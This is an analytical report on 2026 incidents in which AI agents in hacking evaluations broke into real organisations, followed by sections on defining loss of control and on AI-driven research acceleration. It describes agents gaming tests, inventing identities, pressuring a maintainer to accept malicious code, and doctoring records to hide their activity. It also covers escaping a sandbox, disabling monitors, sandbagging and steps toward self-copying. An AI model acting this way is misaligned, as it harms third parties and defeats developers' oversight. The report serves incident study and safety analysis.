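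This supports the view, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training rewards models for cheating in ways that escape notice. It does not rule out Newport's explanation that developers set their agents up carelessly. OpenAI had included impossible tasks by mistake, and weeks earlier its staff had seen agents use the store to reach the internet.

The figures from the independent investigation are estimates. Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had them analysed by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also could not question the main research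 model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

### Anthropic's tests reach three real companies

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, each a single attempt by an agent at a task. In six of these runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

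The agents were looking for a hidden flag in a made-up company's network. Their instructions said that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The internet connection was in fact live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, so the agents could get online without breaking out of anything.

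Each incident involved a different model:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it could not reach the fictional company and broke into the real one, where it took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's network.
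- **An internal research model** could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told something false about where they were. That description fits the research model, which acted on a mistaken belief and stopped after correcting it.

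It fits Mythos 5 less well. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could open the accounts it needed. Anthropic says these efforts fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

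Opus 4.7 is the hardest case to explain as a mistake. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company's system was real, yet it carried on. Anthropic says the model assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, but elsewhere reports this rationalisation in only two of the four runs. The other two look more like indifference than a mistake.

The newest of the three models was the only one that stopped, and Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may respond better. But that model stopped in only one run, in a different scenario from the others. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was also recent and highly capable, and most of its agents did not stop.

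### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the British government. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour the Institute had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what they were forbidden to do with it. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

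One agent running on Mythos 5 took most of these actions in a single sustained effort to get malicious code into a real open-source project, meaning software that volunteers maintain and anyone can use. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is the episode Fourie recounts. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run its code.

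None of the serious attempts worked. A human maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. The Institute found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

Much like OpenAI, the Institute attributes the behavior to the agent's persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks cannot be the whole cause. The Institute does not know when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

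### Why 8% is not the rate for ordinary use

Ten of the 122 runs, or about 8%, involved misbehaviour. This is one of the few published rates of agent misbehaviour, but it describes only those runs, not the chance that any given agent will misbehave.

The rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The average therefore depends on the mix of models the Institute tested.

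The sample is also small, and the runs were not independent, because one agent publicly posted instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. If the runs had been independent, a standard calculation would put the underlying rate for the same mix of models and conditions between about 4% and 14%.

The conditions matter even more. People rarely ask an agent to hack something, and models on sale normally have their classifiers switched on. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers use, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. Such figures can also vary widely between reviews. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The Institute also counted failed attempts, and most of Anthropic's agents had probably never had a working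 internet connection.

Misbehaviour could be a serious problem even at a low rate. If ordinary use were a thousand times safer than the Institute's test, agents would misbehave in 0.008% of runs, or about 80 in every million. Agents in ordinary use may also hold their owner's real passwords, and often nobody reads the record of what they did. The Institute says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but the gym case shows that an agent can harm a stranger while running an errand.

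### What came out later, and what remains unknown

In September, OpenAI adopted a policy of publishing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", as CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports. It released six reports of concerning behaviour at the same time, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). In October, it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical", but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

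On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint says that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. The complaint mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, the software registry RubyGems and Australian government websites, and says that agents got into a foreign government's databases containing health information. No court has tested these claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that AI companies have admitted. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says the suit singles it out for a risk that all large developers face.

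The complaint describes one incident that happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. Detection was much faster than in July, but stopping the agent still depended on someone being available.

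Nobody outside the companies knows how many agent runs there are, so nobody can work out an overall rate of incidents. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, either. Companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and CNA notes that some became public only after independent researchers found them. Hugging Face discovered its own break-in, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing in up to three months. A victim without a good security team may never discover a break-in.

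It is also unclear how much of the behaviour the tests caused. Impossible tasks, missing safeguards and orders to attack all made it more likely. An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same models ordinary work and changing one condition at a time, but none of the reports describes a full experiment of this kind. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse, because that question was outside the agreed scope. In November OpenAI promised four outside groups, including METR, much deeper access to its models and records. According to Inc. Russia, one of them, Apollo Research, is allowed to study only models and training periods agreed in advance.

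### Did the agents have plans of their own?

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls what the Institute saw "genie behavior." A genie grants the wish it hears and ignores everything the person took for granted. On this reading, the agents were given a goal and pursued it past its limits, without any long-term plan of their own.

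Much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own or trying to copy itself out of the test. The Institute says its agent acted as it did to finish the challenge. At Hugging Face, the agents had access that a criminal could have sold or used for blackmail, but they used it to look for clues about their test. The main coordinator was looking for a link to the ExploitGym programs, and seemed to lose interest when its helpers found none. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some of the remaining agents decided to wait until the service recovered.

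The agents sought credentials, administrator rights and extra computers, as we would expect from the argument about instrumental convergence. But they seem to have sought these things to complete their tasks, which fits the narrower version of the argument.

The genie interpretation fits the Hugging Face case only loosely. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular flaws, and the agents tried to get a passing score without doing so, which is specification gaming. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how to cheat, which no one had asked them to do. This habit probably came from OpenAI training the model to cooperate with other agents. Still, it means that an agent can adopt a goal from another agent rather than from a person.

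One of the incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September is also harder to fit into this pattern. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes it as an agent "removing the 'obligation to be subservient'". This could mean that the agent was moving towards independence, or that it deleted an instruction that was blocking its task, as the agents in July got round obstacles to theirs. The agent's later actions would be better evidence than the phrase for deciding between these readings.

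The reports rely heavily on the reasoning that agents write down, and an agent with a hidden plan might leave the plan out. That seems unlikely for the July agents, which wrote openly about cheating and deception and showed little concern that anyone would read their reasoning. But the same openness would be weaker evidence about a model that had learned that people read its reasoning.

A group of agents can also make progress over time without any of them planning far ahead. The first agent on the July message board passed its notes to a successor that had more time left. The agent in the Institute's test left accounts for others to use. On 19 July, agents that ran on a different OpenAI model and had not taken part in the original break-in found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store. They used these to regain administrator control.

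## When does agent misbehaviour become loss of control?

An alert led OpenAI to stop the agents that had regained administrator control on 19 July. People who accept that account still disagree about whether OpenAI had lost control of its agents, largely because they define "loss of control" differently. Some apply the term whenever an agent evades its restrictions for a few days, while others reserve it for a situation that people could escape only with enormous sacrifice, or not at all.

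### Competing definitions

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by a large international group of experts, uses "loss of control" in the strict sense. In its loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The experts distinguish these scenarios from current cases of AI doing things nobody intended. They separately discuss "passive" loss of control, in which people gradually give up influence by relying too much on AI.

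In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, published a brief on the Hugging Face attack. The Panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. This definition does not consider how hard it would be to regain control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, so the two definitions do not come from opposing groups.

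Stuart Russell went further at a summit in New Delhi in November. Hindustan Times reported him as saying, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." As an example, he said OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". He did not formally define the term, but he was evidently counting episodes that had already ended.

The Hugging Face attack therefore counts as loss of control under Russell's definition. It does not count under the Safety Report's, because OpenAI could easily shut down its agents once it knew what they were doing. Under the definition used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the answer depends on how one reads "or". If people must be unable to do any of the three things, the attack does not qualify, because OpenAI did stop the agents. If failing at one of them is enough, it qualifies, because OpenAI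 repeatedly failed to constrain the agents over ten weeks. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is more cautious, calling the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a possible route to loss of control.

Russell's description of the event also goes further than the public evidence supports. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well". dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* notes that agent activity did reach an OpenAI research cluster. But the agents that got into the cluster on 19 July were not the ones that broke into Hugging Face, and nothing published suggests that they locked OpenAI out of its own machines.

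Elsewhere, Russell has described a case that would meet even the strict definition. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he imagines AI systems shutting down American air traffic control for weeks, then taking over the internet when the government tries to take them offline. People could still regain control by shutting the internet down, but Russell estimates that this would cost tens of trillions of dollars and perhaps cause millions of deaths as supply chains collapsed. Regaining control would therefore be "extremely costly" in the Safety Report's sense.

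Looser definitions of loss of control produce large counts. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 340 incidents in a period when no known event met the Safety Report's definition. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. Because the count depends on reports, publicity about Hugging Face may explain part of the rise.

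One can also record such events without deciding whether anyone lost control. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public monitor, classes the attack as an "AI incident" because an AI system caused actual harm. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes warning levels that grade the danger from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms".

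### A test in five questions

A single label hides most of what matters about an incident. It is more useful to ask five separate questions:

1. Could people see what was happening?
2. Could they stop it?
3. How long did that take?
4. Could they undo the damage?
5. Could the system have kept itself running against opposition?

The table applies them to the Hugging Face attack, the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records, a stock-market crash and an imaginary agent. In the crash, on 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped push the main American share indices down 5–6% within minutes, and prices rebounded almost as quickly. The imaginary agent has copied its model to computers that its developer does not own, and earns or steals enough to keep the copies running.

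| Question | Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Anthropic's three break-ins, 2026 | Flash crash, 2010 | Self-sustaining agent (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people see it? | Hugging Face did; OpenAI missed the attack | No; Anthropic found them by searching old records | They saw prices fall, but regulators took months to explain why | Perhaps not; a copy could look like any other customer's program |
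| Could they stop it? | Yes, once they knew | Yes, but the test runs ended before anyone knew | Yes; an exchange paused futures trading | Only by finding every copy |
| How long did it take? | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face | Up to three months to discover | Minutes | Weeks, years or never |
| Could they undo the damage? | Mostly, but nobody can recall copied code | Partly; one model copied data and deleted records | Largely; exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades | Depends on what the agent does |
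| Could it have kept running against opposition? | No sign of it; OpenAI owned the computers the models ran on | No sign of it | No; exchanges and firms could switch the programs off | Yes, by assumption |
| Result | Partial loss of control, for days | Misbehaviour that nobody noticed | Brief loss of control over a market | Lasting loss of control, unless people catch up |

The fifth question separates the imaginary agent from every real case so far. The answers to the other questions have already been bad in real cases. OpenAI missed an attack by its own agents, and Anthropic's models entered other companies' systems without anyone knowing. But in each case the system depended on computers that its developer could switch off.

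An agent can also do permanent harm while people still control it, for example by deleting the only copy of a hospital's records a minute before someone stops it. If an agent has spread to a thousand outside computers, people have already lost control of it, even though it might do no damage for months.

How fast people must react depends on what the agent could do in the meantime. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI took about two hours to stop the run during the escape of 20 September. That would be fast enough if an agent needed three hours to copy itself somewhere else, but too slow if it needed half an hour.

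Nobody has seen a real contest of the kind the fifth question describes. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' credentials, some of them waited for the service to recover. These agents did not fight to stay connected, so their behaviour does not show how well they would have done if they had.

To win such a contest, an agent would have to replace its copies faster than people removed them. Suppose it has 100 copies and each sets up a new one every ten days on average, so that it gains ten copies a day at first. If defenders find and remove 5% of the copies each day, it initially loses five a day, and the total doubles in about two weeks. If they remove 20% a day, it initially loses twenty a day and dies out in roughly six weeks.

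An agent might resist being stopped without having any drive to survive. When an agent works for a long time, its model's context window fills up and the scaffold condenses the earlier text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites real incidents in which this process dropped safety instructions, and the agents then took destructive actions and resisted shutdown. Russell thinks AI that learns from human behaviour is also picking up our survival instinct, which would give it a reason to act pre-emptively against people who threatened it (Hindustan Times, *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, 2026). A scaffold that preserves the user's instructions would prevent resistance caused by lost instructions, but not resistance caused by a survival instinct.

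### What lasting loss of control would require

The Safety Report lists seven abilities that could help an AI system escape human control, but says that experts disagree on the exact combination or level required. It defines them by what a system does, without assuming that the system is conscious. The table lists the report's findings alongside the incidents of the following summer. It combines theory of mind (the ability to infer what people believe and want) with persuasion because the report's chapter on loss of control has no separate finding for either.

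| Ability | Safety Report's finding | Evidence from later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone for long periods | Agents fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress | About 700 agents took part in an attack lasting two and a half days |
| Deception | Fairly simple examples in laboratories | An agent in a British government test invented identities and altered its past activity |
| Theory of mind and persuasion | No separate finding | The same agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and failed |
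| Situational awareness (using information about itself and its circumstances) | Leading models are starting to recognise tests | Mixed; Mythos 5 persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation |
| Evading oversight | Models disabled simulated monitoring in laboratories | About 7% of the July agents in the transcripts falsified records on a small scale |
| Copying and maintaining itself | Models cannot reliably complete key steps | No known case of an agent running its own model on outside computers |

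The laboratory results behind the middle column show how limited the earlier evidence was. In one experiment, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and made false statements about it when confronted. In others, models scored worse than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied code and weights to new servers, but researchers had set up the opportunity and told it that the files were its own.

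The experts concluded that existing systems did not show these abilities consistently in ordinary use and could not combine them over long periods in the real world. Axios repeated that judgement in September and added that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Parts of this are out of date. Agents had already got into real systems by the time Axios published its list. The finding that deception and evasion appeared mainly in laboratories no longer holds. Anadolu reports that the AI Security Institute called its own case the first in which it had seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The claim that agents lose track of long tasks also looks too strong for hacking, although the July agents divided the work among hundreds of runs and used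 computers supplied by OpenAI.

Agents may also have improved faster than the experts assumed. The experts cited research finding that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled every seven months since 2019. By July, the UN Panel put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. Task length grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

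The finding on self-copying has held up best, but some of the steps now look less difficult. The Safety Report lists identity checks at cloud-computing companies among the steps that models could not reliably complete. In the summer, agents opened accounts under invented names, and Mythos 5 tried to raise money for a phone number so that it could open more. Earlier, in December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME agent saw it try to mine cryptocurrency and open a hidden connection to an outside server, according to Hindustan Times. A self-sustaining agent would need money and an outside connection, but it would also need to obtain its own weights, which can be very large and which developers guard, and find enough specialised hardware to run them.

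So the overall judgement still holds, because no public evidence shows a system that can withstand determined efforts to remove it. But the margin is smaller than it was, because several abilities that the experts had seen only in rudimentary form have since appeared outside the laboratory, within a few months of each other.

Standard safety tests do little to settle how much margin remains. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 such tests for agents and ran twelve models through four of them. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the tests' rankings of the models scored 0.10, which is no better than chance. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the four tests covered different dangers, such as obeying a malicious user or following instructions hidden in a web page. Even so, a company could make its agent look safe by choosing a favourable test. The July agents all misbehaved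 without a hacker's involvement, but Li and colleagues found that the field mostly tests pressure from outside, such as attacks by hackers, and gives less attention to risks that arise within the agent.

The Safety Report lists three conditions for loss of control, which are the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. The setting depends on how important the connected systems are, what the agent can reach and what its owner permits it to do. Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment occurred together in the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is true of the break-ins, but lasting loss of control would require much greater capability.

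### Are small failures early versions of a large one?

Some think a permanent loss of control would have the same cause as the summer's incidents. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and has ranked this risk first since 2016, accepts in *'Warning shots' for AI* that the incidents did little damage but warns against expecting that to last. It thinks losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, and perhaps leave humanity permanently without power.

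Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains how misbehaviour and loss of control might be connected. Training that rewards success could give a model several layers of goals: to succeed at its current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general. An agent with the third goal would keep seeking power after finishing its task, while an agent with only the first would have no further use for it. The July attack is good evidence for the first two layers, since OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar cheating. It is weak evidence for the third, because the agents used their access to look for clues about a test.

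The UN Panel supports the view that agent misbehaviour and loss of control are continuous. It argues that greater skill usually improves a system that makes random mistakes but may worsen one that pursues the wrong goal, because the system becomes better at reaching that goal, as Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes from the brief. The Panel places the Hugging Face attack in the second group. If that is right, waiting for more capable models will not solve the problem. The Panel's earlier report had warned that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

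Haldar, however, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He would rather read about it in the dry style of an air-accident report, without agents that are "giddy with excitement". OpenAI's mistakes in setting up and supervising the test give this view considerable support. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thinks better planning could have limited the breach, but also says that models have become powerful enough for testing mistakes to affect real systems. A careless set-up does not explain why the damage from carelessness is growing.

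A more general objection is that a break-in is many steps away from a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes five stages. A dangerous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to intervene, cause damage on the scale of a civilisation, and then defeat attempts to recover. Evidence for one stage does not necessarily support the others. The July attack got through the first stage and a little of the second before Hugging Face intervened successfully. The paper also points out that control can remain adequate even when AI capability grows faster than the means of controlling it, if the safeguards had enough margin to begin with. There is no agreed way to measure either AI capability or the means of controlling it.

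John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Bruce Schneier gave Anadolu contrasting views of the incidents in August. Thickstun accepts that they illustrate an alignment problem, but he warns against calling every such case "rogue AI". He thinks the science-fiction story of an AI that rapidly outgrows human control has not come true. He is also suspicious of the companies' accounts, because dramatic stories about their products attract investors and may help shape regulation in their favour.

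Schneier says that the cases have become too numerous to dismiss as publicity. "It went from, oh, that's interesting, to it's happening everywhere," he told Anadolu. He has the stronger argument on this point, because Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself and the AI Security Institute has no product to sell. But he does not claim that people are about to lose control permanently. He thinks the agents misread what people want, and he worries about powerful models in unauthorised hands. He and Thickstun largely agree on what went wrong. The number of cases answers only the charge that companies exaggerated the problem. Many contained break-ins would show that the fault is common, but they would not show that people would be unable to contain the next one.

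The continuity view would gain support if more capable models, working under the same safeguards, took longer to stop, or if an agent that had lost its access worked to regain it after its task was over. An agent that moved its own model to outside computers without being told to would be stronger evidence. The sceptics' view would gain support if ordinary repairs, such as solvable tasks, properly separated networks and an automatic cut-off, nearly eliminated the behaviour and kept doing so as models improved. The much lower rate of attacks under the settings that OpenAI's customers use supports the sceptics. The September escape supports continuity because tighter security did not prevent it, though it was a single run.

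Incident counts alone will not show when agent misbehaviour becomes loss of control, because they rise when people run more agents or look harder for incidents. Researchers would also need to know how many runs took place, under what safeguards, and how long each intervention took. The companies hold those records, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

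## How much AI research do AI agents direct, and could it accelerate itself?

AI companies hold most of the records of how much of the companies' research AI agents do. Anthropic says that its model Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August 2026. Outside reviewers estimate that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. These figures don't show whether AI research can keep speeding up without more people or hardware. That depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

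### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

- **AL0:** AI plays no part in the work.
- **AL3 ("collaborates"):** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
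- **AL4 ("leads"):** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no person involved.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

"Leads" suggests more independence than the definition requires. At AL4, a researcher might ask Claude to test whether a change in the training data improves a model's arithmetic. Claude would write the code, run the experiment and report the result. It would direct itself in choosing subtasks and methods, but the researcher would have chosen the question and would decide what to do with the answer.

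Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model might overrate work by a similar model. Small rating errors would not explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but a change in how staff record their work might explain some of it.

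The supervision is also more limited than the word suggests. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions it analysed that month. A separate system examines the records afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to people.

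Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged. Together, these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which the system sends about one in every one to two million to people. Researchers presumably also look at the results of the tasks they set, but software does nearly all of the monitoring for dangerous behaviour.

### What agents can do without help

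OpenAI uses a different standard, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, it announced that it had reached this goal, based on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the OpenAI agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene.

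An intern who needs help can still save a researcher a lot of time, and the figure does not distinguish a one-line hint from a rescue. But it does mean that OpenAI's agents often could not finish even a day's work alone. The company's next goal is an AI researcher that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

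In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and companies have released stronger models since. The judges may also have been hard to satisfy because they had worked on the questions themselves. Even so, the study suggests that engineering and producing worthwhile research are separate abilities, and that agents are better at engineering.

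Benchmarks usually test the engineering part of AI research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. But because the paper already supplies a worthwhile question and a working method, CORE-Bench doesn't test whether a model can find either.

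Researchers are also running out of harder tests. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. In a further review of public models published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) wrote that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

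### Why a large share of the work can bring a small speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with steps that must be done one after another. If AI makes 26 days of the work instantaneous, the project takes 74 days and runs 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI makes 80 days of the work instantaneous, the project takes 20 days and runs five times as fast.

Under Amdahl's law, a project can run at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast if a share s of its serial work becomes instantaneous. The actual speed-up is smaller because AI also takes time. If AI does 80 days of a 100-day project four times as fast, that work still takes 20 days. The other 20 days of work bring the total to 40, so the project runs only 2.5 times as fast.

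Anthropic has applied the same law to itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company identified human code review as the current bottleneck. Writing code faster only lengthens the review queue unless review speeds up too.

Anthropic's 26% comes from an index that does not measure shares of time, so putting it into the formula does not show that Claude can speed up the company's research by at most 1.35 times. Claude might lead many short tasks while people spend most of their time on a few long ones, which would make the speed-up smaller. The tasks it leads might also run alongside other work, so that finishing them sooner would not shorten the project.

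The speed-up could also be larger. Claude only collaborates on most of the remaining work, but it saves time there too. It also lets researchers try things they would otherwise skip, such as running ten versions of an experiment instead of one. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, so it leaves out the benefit of the nine extra versions.

Code output exaggerates the speed-up far more. Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If code were a good measure of progress, the average engineer would now be doing a year of 2024 work in about eight days, which nobody at Anthropic claims. Rai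 also reports that engineers spend less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing what Claude writes.

Employees' own estimates are much higher than the measured speed-up. In informal Slack polls in October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

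METR (2026) had raised similar doubts about an earlier survey in May, criticising the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and citing its own previous research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind. When Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* estimated, with low confidence, that the equivalent speed-up in human labour was only about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering. The speed-up can be smaller than the gain in output because someone who builds four tools in a day instead of one has quadrupled their output, but the project may have needed only one of them.

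### METR's estimate of the pace

A better approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff did this in an investigation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic let them interview its researchers and gave them data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models.

METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, METR estimated that the pace was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

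METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to remove at least 40% of the serial research time to do that, assuming that progress speeds up as much as the work does. That is well above the 26% of work that Claude leads, which is consistent with researchers telling METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon.

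The doubling may overstate how much AI progress has accelerated. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. And a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research effort, so scores could rise twice as fast without researchers making discoveries twice as fast.

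Scores can also mislead when AI helps decide which changes to keep. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a system scored higher on its own acceptance tests while independent checks found that its answers were correct less often. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but the risk grows as models take over more of the testing.

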